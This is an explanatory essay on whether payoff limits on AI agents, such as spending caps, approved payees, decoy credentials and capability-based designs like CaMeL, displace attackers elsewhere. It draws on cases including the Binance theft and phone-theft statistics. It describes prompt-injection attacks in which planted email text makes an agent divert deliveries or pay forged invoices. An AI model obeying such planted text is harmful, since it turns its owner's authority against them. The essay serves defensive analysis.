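OpenAI sells agents, and its guide contains advice and invented cases but doesn't measure how much any control reduces losses. Zscaler's test with the fake licence doesn't show how much a spending limit would help, because its agent had none. The case for payment limits therefore rests mostly on how they work and on experience with card fraud.

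### Decoy credentials

The workshop could also leave a false supplier login, which security engineers call a honeytoken, among the assistant's files. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so the supplier can raise an alarm when someone tries. In situational crime prevention terms, this increases the thief's risk but does little to reduce the reward, since the real logins are still worth just as much.

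The alarm can still limit the damage by prompting the owner to cancel the real logins. If a thief steals four real logins and one decoy and tries them in random order, the thief will use an average of two real ones before reaching the decoy. With four decoys, the average falls to 0.8. But a thief who tries all the logins at once would get into every real account before anyone could respond.

A decoy credential has to look genuine to work. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, generated decoys from the character patterns of real credentials and set the alarm threshold statistically. They combined this with probes that look inside a model for signs that it is about to reveal a credential, and with a running total of how much it may have leaked over a conversation. In experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, the probes distinguished credential-seeking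 prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. That result doesn't show how often a real thief would try a decoy.

Decoys have two other weaknesses. They won't detect an attacker who has the assistant divert a load of timber, because that attacker never needs to use one. And an assistant that searches through files for a missing setting, as the coding assistant in the November report did, might try a decoy itself. That would falsely signal a theft, but it would also warn the owner that the assistant was reading too much.

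### An expenses assistant before and after

Suppose a firm with 40 employees has an AI assistant that reads receipts, books travel and repays staff. The firm gave it a reusable company card, access to the finance manager's full mailbox and a permanent login to the expenses system. All the figures here are invented, and the bank is assumed to refund nothing.

The firm's assistant can use a card with a limit of £10,000 a month, and the firm checks the statement when the month ends. Through the expenses system, the assistant can pay up to £5,000 a day to any bank account, and the firm checks those payments after 20 working days. It also has access to a mailbox of 60,000 messages. A single planted instruction could make the assistant send all of this money and all of the messages to a thief.

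The firm then makes these changes:

- The card issuer supplies a single-use number for each booking. It allows £200 per booking and £400 a day, and only at approved travel companies. The finance manager can approve more, and checks the bookings every morning.
- Staff forward receipts to a separate mailbox. The assistant sees one claim at a time, with up to ten receipts, and can write only to colleagues.
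- A broker logs in to the expenses system. The assistant gets a token that lasts 15 minutes, works on one machine and covers one claim.
- The system holds each repayment for a day and pays only into bank accounts in the payroll records, which the assistant can't change. The manager must approve claims above £200.

| What the attacker targets | Largest loss before | Largest loss after |
|---|---|---|
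| Card | £10,000 | £400 |
| Expenses login | £100,000 | £200 |
| Mailbox | 60,000 messages, and any account whose password the thief can reset by email | 10 receipts, if the attacker finds a way to get them out |
| Total money | £110,000 | £600 |

The "after" column assumes that the limits work, that the attacker fools the assistant during one claim, and that nobody cancels the false repayment during its one-day hold. An outsider would gain even less than the firm loses, because the £200 would go to an employee's account and a train ticket in an employee's name is hard to sell. A dishonest employee could gain more by planting text in a receipt and collecting the £200.

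The assistant is also less useful than it was.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repay a £30 taxi fare | Within minutes | The next day |
| Book a £350 hotel room | At once | After the manager approves |
| Book with a new travel company | At once | After someone adds it to the list |
| Find a receipt that an employee forgot to send | Searches the mailbox | Impossible |
| Ask a hotel for a missing invoice | Sends an email | Impossible, so an employee has to write |
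| Renew a travel subscription | Automatic | Impossible |

If the assistant handles 400 tasks a month and 15% of them need two minutes of the manager's time, approvals take two hours a month. At £30 an hour, that costs £720 a year. The redesign cuts the largest possible financial loss by £109,400. If every successful attack took the maximum, the approvals would pay for themselves once the yearly chance of such an attack exceeded about 0.7%, or 1 in 150. This calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the system and the time staff spend forwarding receipts, but it also leaves out the value of the 60,000 messages.

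The £600 figure depends on people as well as software. If the manager approves a false £3,000 booking without reading it, the firm loses £3,000. If nobody checks the bookings for 20 working days and an attacker fools the assistant on each day, the card losses reach £8,000. That is not far below the original £10,000, but the attacker would need 20 successes instead of one.

A thief who broke into the broker would get the permanent login that the assistant no longer has. The expenses system would still pay only into employees' accounts, because that rule doesn't depend on the broker. But an attacker who stole nothing could still fool the assistant into booking trips that nobody wants or rejecting an honest claim, because its job requires permission to do both.

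## If there is nothing to steal, do attackers borrow the agent's authority?

A thief who can't get the workshop's supplier password may not need it, because the assistant logs in whenever it places an order. The thief only has to influence what the assistant orders or where the timber goes. Programmers ran into this problem about 50 years ago, in a case that involved no theft.

### The compiler and the billing file

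*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form a computer can run.

1. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file where it should write its debugging notes.
2. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its own home directory.
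3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the notes replaced the bills.

The customer never had permission to change the billing file. The compiler did what its programmers intended. Hardy points out that its code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the new permission.

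Hiding passwords would not have helped, because the attack didn't use any. The operating system checked the compiler's permission when it should have checked the customer's. A credential broker can fail in the same way. It confirms that the workshop's assistant has permission to order timber, adds the password and sends the order, even if a stranger's email supplied the delivery address.

Tymshare found that the obvious repairs didn't work. It couldn't stop the compiler from writing to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send their notes there. Protecting only the billing file by name wasn't enough, because its directory held other sensitive files. New exceptions made some secure programs vulnerable, while new restrictions broke legitimate ones. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors". The workshop's owner could end up in the same position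 by adding a rule after every incident. For example, a ban on new delivery addresses would stop the thief but also prevent the assistant from sending oak straight to a customer's house.

### Why a language model is harder to repair

Tymshare's programmers could at least find the line of code that caused the problem. They added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, its own for the statistics or the customer's for the notes. This would have stopped the attack, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

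David C argues that a language model can't be repaired in this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Because the model doesn't separate instructions from data, a programmer has no faulty line of code to correct.

David C therefore recommends that developers assume a successful attack could do as much damage as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. Before connecting the assistant to the supplier account, the workshop's owner should ask what a stranger could do with the same access. If that risk is unacceptable, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model at all.

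The best models have become much harder to fool since he wrote this in December 2025. That doesn't refute him, because his argument is about whether anyone can rule out a successful attack, and an attack that works once in a thousand attempts hasn't been ruled out.

### What hiding the password does achieve

Hiding the password still makes the thief's job harder. Suppose a thief with the password could divert five loads of oak, worth £400 each, before anyone changed the password. One successful attack would then bring in £2,000. Without the password, the thief has to fool the assistant again for every load. If each email has a 1% chance of working, five loads would take 500 emails on average.

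Five hundred emails cost almost nothing to send, but they give the owner and the email provider far more chances to notice something odd. Hardening also becomes more useful, because the thief has to get past it five times instead of once. If hardening cut the success rate to 0.1%, stealing the five loads would take 5,000 emails.

However, the thief still gets £400 of oak each time they fool the assistant with an email. They could also ask the assistant for something that lasts, such as a new login or a permanent change of delivery address, and would then need to fool it only once.

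### Stolen phones

Phone theft is probably the closest physical parallel, because a thief can sell a phone or use it to get into its owner's accounts. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops a thief from erasing an iPhone and setting it up again without the owner's account password. This made a stolen iPhone much harder to resell.

In June 2014, New York's attorney general published figures on what happened next in three cities. The New York row compares the first five months of 2014 with the same months of 2013, and the other rows compare roughly six months before and after the lock was introduced.

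| City | Apple devices | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Robberies down 19%, thefts from the person down 29% | Up more than 40% |
| San Francisco | Robberies down 38% | Up 12% |
| London | Thefts down 24% | Up 3% |

Most Samsung phones had no comparable lock during this period, so some thieves may have switched to them. But Samsung phones were also becoming more common. The published figures are percentages without counts, so they don't show how far the rise in Samsung thefts offset the fall in Apple thefts. The officials who published them were campaigning for a law requiring such locks.

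In February 2023, Joanna Stern and Nicole Nguyen reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on thieves who got around the lock by watching people enter their passcodes in bars before taking their phones. With the passcode, a thief could change the password to the owner's Apple account, lock the owner out and use passwords saved on the phone to open banking apps. One victim in New York lost about $10,000 within a day.

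This looks like the switch that the workshop's owner might fear, in which thieves who can't sell the loot start using the access that comes with it. But there are reasons to doubt that the lock caused it. Almost ten years passed between the two events, and in that time people put their banking, payments and saved passwords on their phones. That would have given thieves more reason to want access to a phone even without Apple's lock. There also seems to be no count of passcode thefts over those years, so nobody can compare their growth with the fall in ordinary phone theft.

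The passcode also restored the phone's resale value, because a thief could use it to turn off the lock. Aaron Johnson, a convicted thief whom Stern later interviewed in a Minnesota prison, described emptying victims' accounts and then selling their phones. He claimed to have made around $20,000 from phones and tablets on a good weekend, not counting what he took from the accounts. For Johnson, stealing from bank accounts added to his resale income. The sequence is consistent with displacement to a new method, but it doesn't show that thieves turned to bank accounts because they could no longer sell phones.

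Apple responded in January 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, it requires the owner's face or fingerprint to reveal saved passwords, and the passcode no longer works as a substitute. Changing the account password also requires an hour's wait and a second scan. Apple accepted that thieves would sometimes learn the passcode and reduced what they could do with it. A thief could still unlock the phone and open any app that lacked its own protection, and owners at first had to turn the feature on.

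The Metropolitan Police recorded about 64,000 stolen phones in London in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024, and the number fell by roughly 12% in 2025. These totals are weak evidence of Stolen Device Protection's effect, because they don't separate thieves who wanted access to bank accounts from those who wanted the handset. Locks had made stolen phones harder to sell, but some markets remained, and many thieves evidently still wanted the handset. In October 2025 the police announced that they had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year.

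Phone theft is a useful but imperfect comparison for attacks on agents. A bank that receives a request from the owner's phone has much the same problem as a supplier that receives an order from the workshop's assistant. But the phone thief has to get close enough to see the owner's passcode and steal it, while someone who plants text in an email needs neither a credential nor physical proximity. An attacker could also switch from asking for a card number to asking for a delivery by changing one sentence, while phone thieves had to learn to watch for passcodes. If anything, switching should be easier for someone attacking an agent, though this is an inference from the effort involved and nobody has measured it.

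### The Binance theft

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved borrowed authority on a far larger scale. Binance (2026) puts the assets affected at about $6.34 billion, of which it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the sequence of events from Binance's report, which refers to the three engineers by letter.

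| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A downloaded a tampered software tool through a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. | Knowledge of who worked on the company's wallets |
| September | Engineer B downloaded a coding "assignment" during a fake job interview. | Control of B's work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used an internal AI tool from B's computer to compromise the computers of A and Engineer C. | A token on A's computer that gave permission to deploy software |
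| 29 October | From C's computer, the attackers used A's stolen credentials to deploy a program and run a malicious script. | Withdrawals from Binance's wallets |

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes the same sequence. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Neither account describes anyone fooling the AI tool. The attackers controlled B's computer, so the tool may have treated their requests as B's and used whatever access it had. Binance later rebuilt the tool's access controls, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. If that explanation is right, training the tool to resist planted text would not have helped, because there was no planted text. The tool would have needed less access, or a way to check that B was making the request.

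The attackers still needed a stored credential, the token from A's computer, to deploy their program, even though Binance had changed all of A's credentials in June. If the token had been tied to A's computer, it would not have worked on C's. But the attackers had also compromised A's computer, so they might have deployed the program from there instead.

The last step resembles Hardy's case most closely. The secret that ultimately controls a cryptocurrency wallet is its private key, and Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any had leaked. The attackers instead submitted withdrawals through Binance's own system. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their script targeted the service that signs transactions for the wallets. That service worked roughly like a credential broker, which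 uses a secret on behalf of programs that never see it, so the attackers could apparently take the money without obtaining the keys.

The first transfers took four minutes and removed 233.46 million of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. The last came nearly four hours after the first. Binance had suspended withdrawals by then, but AsiaOne reports that this alone could not stop every transfer, and that Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel the attackers' authorisations. An hourly limit on the amount leaving the wallets might have saved most of the money, if the attackers couldn't bypass it too. At $200 million an hour, for instance, four hours of theft would have cost about $800 million. Customers might also have hit the limit when withdrawing their own money on a busy day.

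The attackers in this theft used both stolen credentials and the company's own tools, choosing whichever got them to the next step. They still had things to steal, so the theft doesn't show that attackers turn to borrowed authority when there is nothing to steal.

### Sending the permission with the request

Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies something and gives its holder permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file instead of typing the file's name. The compiler would have a separate capability for the statistics. A customer who had no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack would fail without anyone writing a rule about billing.

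Programmers can do something similar on ordinary computers today. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a small launcher program that opens the customer's file using its own limited permissions, then passes the compiler only the open file. The compiler can't reach another file by guessing its name.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security company, recommends giving AI agents capabilities, which are permissions for specific actions. In the workshop, the owner could ask for £400 of oak from the usual supplier, delivered to the usual address, and the software would create a permission for that order only. The thief's email would carry no permission, so the assistant might believe every word of it and still be unable to send the oak elsewhere.

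This works well for precise requests, but people often want an assistant so that they don't have to be precise. "Deal with this morning's post" could involve paying a bill, changing an order or writing to a customer. The software can't determine which permissions the assistant will need until somebody has read the post. If it grants all of them in advance, the thief's paragraph can influence how the assistant uses them.

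Capabilities have a similar weakness in theory. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary permission lists but don't prevent every confused deputy attack. A program that properly holds several capabilities can still let an outsider influence which one it uses. The risk is greater for a language model, because its main job is to read text and decide what to do.

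David C describes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, it temporarily has only that person's privileges. A stranger can ask the workshop for a price list but can't order timber on its account, so while the assistant reads a stranger's email, it can't order timber either. The rule would stop the assistant from paying the forged invoice. It would also stop the assistant from paying a genuine invoice without approval from the owner or a separate program, because the supplier has no right to spend the workshop's money.

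Hardy also warns against adding capabilities to a system that keeps its old permissions, since some systems that tried this ended up with the disadvantages of both. The warning applies to most businesses using agents, because their suppliers and banks still rely on accounts and passwords. Hardy had a commercial interest, as his company sold a system built entirely on capabilities, but a carefully limited permission does achieve little if the assistant can also log in with a password.

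### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by planning the agent's actions before it reads anything from outside. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. If the workshop's owner asked it to pay this month's timber bill, it would work roughly like this:

1. One language model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program: find the supplier's latest invoice, extract the amount and pay it to the supplier.
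2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it can't act on a planted instruction.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against a set of rules. One rule might forbid a payment to any account number that came from an email.

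The thief's paragraph can mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to the program. The rules in step 4 are needed because an attacker could otherwise change a detail the program relies on. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker could redirect the document by changing the address in the notes, without adding any instructions.

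CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set that includes email, banking and travel booking, with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security. An earlier version of their paper reported 67%. Without CaMeL, the agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

"Provable" means that planted text cannot make the system break its rules, provided the software has no bugs. The rules may still be wrong. If no rule limits the amount, a forged invoice could make the workshop overpay its real supplier. The second model could also give the owner a false summary of an email, because writing a summary isn't a forbidden action. The system also sometimes has to ask the user for approval, and users may stop reading the requests.

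The approach seems to reduce performance more when an agent has to react to what it sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes out the whole task in advance, including how to respond to different things that might appear. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. Planted instructions could not add to the plan, but an attacker could still change what was on the screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of it. The researchers had to add further protection against this.

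A design like CaMeL therefore suits the workshop's routine orders better than its morning post. It limits an attacker's choices, but the owner still has to make sure none of the remaining ones is too expensive for the workshop.

### Which limits still work against borrowed authority

Measures that protect credentials vary widely in how much they help when an attacker acts through the assistant instead of stealing the credentials. The table assumes that other software enforces each limit and that the assistant can't change it.

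| Limit | Thief who wants to take a credential | Thief who acts through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden password | Gets nothing to reuse or sell | Can do as much damage with each success |
| Token tied to one machine | Can't use a copy elsewhere | Not affected, because the assistant uses the right machine |
| Token for one task | Gets very little | Can still misuse that task |
| Spending cap | Can spend only up to the cap | Can spend only up to the cap |
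| Approved payees and delivery addresses | Can't send money or goods elsewhere | Can't send money or goods elsewhere |
| Delay before payment | May lose the money if the owner notices | May lose the money if the owner notices |

The spending cap, the approved lists and the delay apply to the payment or delivery, whoever requests it, so they work against both a thief who has stolen the password and one who has fooled the assistant. For example, the timber supplier could obstruct both thieves by refusing to deliver to a new address until the owner confirms it by phone. But if only the workshop's broker checks the address, a thief with the password can log in to the supplier directly and avoid the check.

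In the earlier example, hiding the password cut the thief's gain from one successful attack from £2,000 to £400. A supplier that delivered only to approved addresses could cut the gain to almost nothing, whether or not the password was hidden. An owner with time for only one measure should probably choose the address restriction, even though a leaked password sounds more alarming. The password would still be worth protecting, since a thief could use it to read the workshop's prices or cancel its orders.

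Caps and approved lists don't stop every attack. A dishonest seller on the approved list can get the assistant to buy more than the workshop needs, just as a criminal in authorised push payment fraud gets the real account holder to send the money. Caps and lists also don't stop someone from making the assistant recommend bad timber or approve a dishonest job applicant, because those actions don't involve a payment. The owner can limit such actions only by removing the assistant's permission to do them or by having a person check the result.

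## Do attackers move to other systems, and how could anyone tell?

Suppose the workshop has capped spending on its assistant's card and the timber supplier delivers only to approved addresses. A thief can now gain very little by stealing from the assistant or acting through it. But the thief still needs money, and can use the same mailing list and skill at forging invoices against somebody else.

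### Where the thief could go

Another business's agent is the easiest alternative target, because the attacker can send the same email to every address on the list. September's Gray Swan tests also showed that some agents are much easier to fool than others. But the tests don't show that anyone has moved to the weaker agents, and they didn't measure how much owners let those agents spend.

The thief could also deceive the workshop's owner, who can approve a larger payment or add an address to the supplier's list. Any limit that leaves a decision to a person makes that person a more valuable target. British card thieves, for example, began tricking customers into giving them one-time passcodes. Criminals still target people. The Binance theft involved a fake job interview, and the Silent Ransom gang phones staff at law firms, but there is no sign that an agent's limits drove either group to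 do so.

Agents also depend on other people's code, such as plug-ins and the libraries that connect them to a model. An attacker who tampers with this code can reach every agent that installs it without fooling any of them. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that in March a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised several code repositories, including some tied to LiteLLM, a library that links programs to AI models. A newsletter from the security vendor Pixee (2026) describes a campaign with 7,600 fake repositories. More than 800 posed as AI tools or as connectors between agents and other software, but most posed as something else.

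An attacker who tampers with a tool's code can also get around some payoff limits. The bank would still refuse a payment above the workshop's cap, but a limit inside the tool might no longer work.

Finally, the thief could attack ordinary software. Someone who broke into the timber supplier's website might be able to redirect every customer's deliveries without messaging any agent.

### Is AI making ordinary software cheaper to attack?

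In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could each let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them.

AI models helped change that. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers needed two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug into working attacks.

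Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, that also let strangers run code. The company found it in about ten hours with $25 of computing time, and says brokers who buy such flaws would pay orders of magnitude more. The $25 doesn't count the researchers' skill or any searches that found nothing. If only one search in 40 succeeded, for example, each discovery would cost $1,000 in computing time, which might still be much less than the flaw would sell for.

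Cheaper attacks on software would raise *B*, the profit an attacker could make elsewhere. In the hypothetical campaign against 100,000 agents, an attacker with a *B* of $5,000 leaves when the gain from each fooled agent falls below $7.10. If AI raised *B* to $20,000, the same attacker would leave when the gain fell below $22.10. Less strict payoff limits would then be enough to drive attackers away from agents, but more of those attackers would harm somebody else.

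However, defenders can use the same models, and every flaw they fix first leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security companies to prepare the fixes. If defenders keep finding and fixing flaws first, attacking ordinary software could become less profitable, although a fix protects only the servers whose owners install it.

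What happened next suggests that a powerful flaw doesn't immediately help every criminal. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after the fixes. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a huge rise in attempts but "limited success" among criminals. Whittaker expected a wave of break-ins but saw none at first, probably because the flaws were hard to exploit and the largest web hosts had received the fixes early.

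Some skilled attackers did succeed. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into the network. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The PHP case is evidence that AI can make ordinary software easier to attack, at least for experts. But none of these accounts suggests that the people attacking PHP had previously attacked AI agents, so the case isn't evidence of displacement.

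### Does automation remove the familiarity barrier?

Street offenders tend to stay close to what they know, partly because most learn their skills from peers and experience, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The workshop's thief would normally need a long time to learn how to break into a server.

AI might remove much of that barrier. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* describes combining several flaws to take over a WordPress server. Calif's researchers estimate that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks, but they did it in under an hour with the coding agent Codex. Criminals seem to be getting similar help. Google's researchers found one criminal group with an attack on a previously unknown flaw, and the group had probably used AI to build it.

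On the other hand, the people who needed less than an hour were already experts who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked. Calif said it made its PHP discovery using only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Other criminals could presumably have used similar models, but few seem to have had much success with the PHP flaws.

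Offenders also need to learn some things that aren't technical. A thief who breaks into a server still has to find a buyer for the data, move the money and work out whom to trust. A model can explain how criminals do these things, but it can't introduce the thief to a reliable buyer.

The evidence so far suggests that automation makes experts much faster, but there is less evidence about its effect on beginners. Researchers could test this by giving novices and experts the same model and unpatched test server, then recording how many in each group break in. The answer may hardly matter for the workshop's thief, though, because sending forged invoices to people takes no new skill.

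### What each kind of attacker might do

The three predictors of displacement are motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and opportunity. The table applies them to people who attack AI agents. All its entries are inferences from ordinary crime and fraud, and the confidence ratings are rough judgments.

| Attacker | Expected response to payoff limits | Likeliest destination | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
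|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional thief | Moves | People, or agents with weaker limits | Moderate | Attacks on limited agents fall, with no rise in either place |
| Casual thief with a rented tool | Often gives up | Whatever else the tool can attack | Low | Casual thieves move as often as professionals |
| Spy | Keeps the target, changes the method | The same organisation's staff or software | Moderate | Spies lose interest in organisations that limit their agents |
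| Promoter | Carries on | None | High | Planted recommendations become rarer after card limits |
| Vandal | Gives up, or looks for something else to break | Agents that can still delete files | Low | Attempts continue where deletion is impossible |
| Former employee with a grudge | Keeps the victim, changes the method | The employer's staff, accounts or reputation | Moderate | The person starts attacking unrelated businesses |
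| Prankster, or site owner who wants AI visitors to leave | Carries on | None | High | Such pages become rarer as limits spread |
| Researcher | Carries on | None | High | Researchers publish fewer attacks on agents that hold nothing valuable |

Professional thieves score high on all three predictors. The main reason to doubt that they would deceive people more if they lost the income from agents is that many of them may already be doing it as often as they can.

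Unlike thieves, spies can't replace one organisation's secrets with another's. A spy who wants the workshop's designs for a government office won't get them from the joinery's customer list, and would instead look for another way into the workshop, perhaps through a flaw in its website.

Some attackers may stop without turning to another crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that blocking a crime can make lawful ways of meeting the same need more appealing. A timber merchant who could no longer influence assistants with planted text might buy an advertisement instead. An assistant that checked prices for itself might lead the merchant to make that switch, but card limits wouldn't.

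### From theft to extortion

Even if an agent's payments are limited, an attacker could still extort money from its owner. A thief who can't take money through the workshop's assistant could have it delete or scramble the order book, then demand payment to restore the book. This would be malign displacement if it did more harm than the theft it replaced.

The hypothetical campaign, which fools 1,000 agents, shows how this could happen. After limits cut the gain per agent from $50 to $1, theft is no longer profitable. Suppose the attacker turns to extortion and demands $200 from each owner for the return of their files. 2% of the owners pay and get their files back, and the rest each spend $200 replacing theirs.

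| | Theft before limits | Theft after limits | Extortion after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's profit | $47,900 | −$1,100 | $1,900 |
| Victims' losses | $50,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

The attacker earns far less than before, while the victims lose four times as much. These figures are invented, but damage can easily exceed the attacker's gain, because an extortionist harms everyone to collect from a few. An owner who limits only payments may therefore leave attackers free to use extortion, the more harmful option. The backups and the ban on deleting files that protect the workshop from vandals would also reduce this risk.

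Displacement can also be malign when the crime stays the same but shifts to more vulnerable people or a smaller group of victims, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. If thieves who had been taking £50 from businesses turned to pensioners' savings, society might be worse off even with fewer thefts. Small firms that can't afford to set up limits might also end up with a larger share of the attacks.

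### Should anyone advertise the limits?

A limit can deter attackers who don't know about it only by making them lose money. In the hypothetical campaign, the share of agents that would need limits to make random attacks unprofitable depends heavily on hardening and the cost of preparation.

| Campaign | Average gain per fooled agent needed to carry on | Share of agents that must yield nothing |
|---|---|---|
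| Original campaign | $2.10 | 96% |
| Hardening cuts the success rate tenfold | $21 | 58% |
| AI cuts preparation from $2,000 to $200 | $0.30 | 99.4% |

The required share is 1 − (the gain an attacker needs to carry on ÷ $50), where $50 is what an unprotected agent yields. Hardening lowers this share a great deal because fewer successful attacks then have to cover the cost of the campaign. If attacks are cheap to prepare, the share rises close to 100%.

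Advertising the limits could persuade attackers to give up sooner, but it could also direct them to agents without limits. Which effect matters more depends on how much each attempt costs. Suppose nine-tenths of the 100,000 agents yield nothing and carry public notices of this. An attacker who ignores the notices and emails every agent makes $2,900, while one who emails only the unprotected tenth saves $90 in sending costs and makes $2,990. The notices therefore give the attacker little reason to change behaviour, and the unprotected agents get the email either way.

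An attacker who spends a week studying each company has more reason to read such a notice. It might persuade them to choose another company, much as Mexican car thieves stole the same models in states where the cars had no trackers.

So a workshop probably gains little by announcing its own limits. A developer with limits in every copy of its assistant has more reason to announce them. It could say that the assistant never sees passwords and that a bank limits its payments, without giving the amount, because a thief who knows that the cap is £50 will ask for £49. Even a general notice could lead attackers to try something else, such as diverting deliveries, so the developer should limit those actions before publishing it.

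### The weighted displacement quotient

The weighted displacement quotient is a standard way for criminologists to estimate how much of a measure's benefit is lost because crime moves to other targets, or how much those targets also benefit. It uses crime counts from three groups: the protected targets, similar unprotected targets that offenders might turn to, and a control group that neither the measure nor displaced offenders affect. The control group shows how crime was changing anyway.

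quotient = change in (unprotected ÷ control) ÷ change in (protected ÷ control)

Suppose a developer adds payoff limits to some of its agents and counts attacks for a year before and a year after.

| Group | Incidents before | Incidents after | Divided by control, before | Divided by control, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected agents | 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Similar unprotected agents | 100 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
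| Control group | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.02 ÷ −0.10 = −0.2, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain. The protected agents had 100 fewer incidents and the unprotected ones had 20 more. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole gain, and one below −1 that it had outweighed the gain. A positive quotient would mean that the unprotected agents had benefited too. These interpretations apply only if there was a gain, meaning that incidents among the protected agents fell relative to the control group.

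The control group can change the answer completely. If incidents in that group had risen to 1,200, the unprotected agents' 120 would still be a tenth of that number, and the quotient would be zero because attacks on those agents had grown no faster than attacks in general.

A rise of 20 could also easily be due to chance. If incidents occur independently, the difference between two counts of around 100 typically varies by about 15. The same quotient would be much more convincing with ten times as many incidents in every group.

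A control group is also harder to find for agents than for streets. A burglar from one estate is unlikely to travel to a distant town, but an attacker can email any agent. If the 20 displaced attacks had spread evenly over the unprotected and control groups, both would have grown by about 1.8%, and the quotient would have been zero even though attackers had moved.

The quotient also treats all incidents as equally serious. Suppose each of the original incidents cost £50, while the 20 extra ones were diverted loads of oak worth £400 each. Losses would fall by £5,000 among the protected agents and rise by £8,000 among the others. If the control group's losses stayed the same, a quotient based on losses would be −1.6. Detecting malign displacement therefore requires recording the damage as well as the number of attacks.

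### How long to keep counting

Research on New York's subway shows how misleading a short study can be. Crime fell even during hours without extra police, a drop known as the phantom effect. Chaiken and colleagues checked this effect against robberies of the transit authority, mostly at token booths. The police probably heard about nearly all of these robberies, because clerks had to account for missing money.

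| Transit authority robberies, 1965 | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., extra police from April | 23 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 a.m. to 8 p.m., no extra police | 22 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

A count that ended in June would have shown a 91% fall in robberies during the day, when there were no extra police. This would have looked like a remarkable diffusion of benefits, but by December, about eight months after the change, daytime robberies had almost returned to their earlier level. Serious crime on the subway as a whole took nearly two years to do so, and by 1970 its hourly rate was about 6.5 times as high by day as at night.

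That pattern could be displacement from night to day, but Chaiken and colleagues caution that daytime crime might have grown anyway. They doubt that the schoolchildren who robbed people in the afternoon would have switched to the night if the patrols had ended. They also suggest that a new measure can at first reduce crime by more than its effectiveness justifies, because word spreads that the odds have changed.

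The patrols increased the risk of arrest but didn't change the reward, so we can't use eight months as a prediction for AI agents. Attackers might learn faster because they can send thousands of emails in a day, or more slowly because they can't see why an attack failed. The subway result is still a good reason to follow agents for well over eight months, and preferably for two years.

### A study that could find out

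Developers often release new features to some customers before others, so they could introduce payoff limits to customers in a random order and compare those who have the limits with those who don't yet. This would be a fairer comparison than letting customers choose, because those who volunteer may already be more careful. The groups should use the same model throughout, so that an update that makes agents harder to fool isn't mistaken for an effect of the limits.

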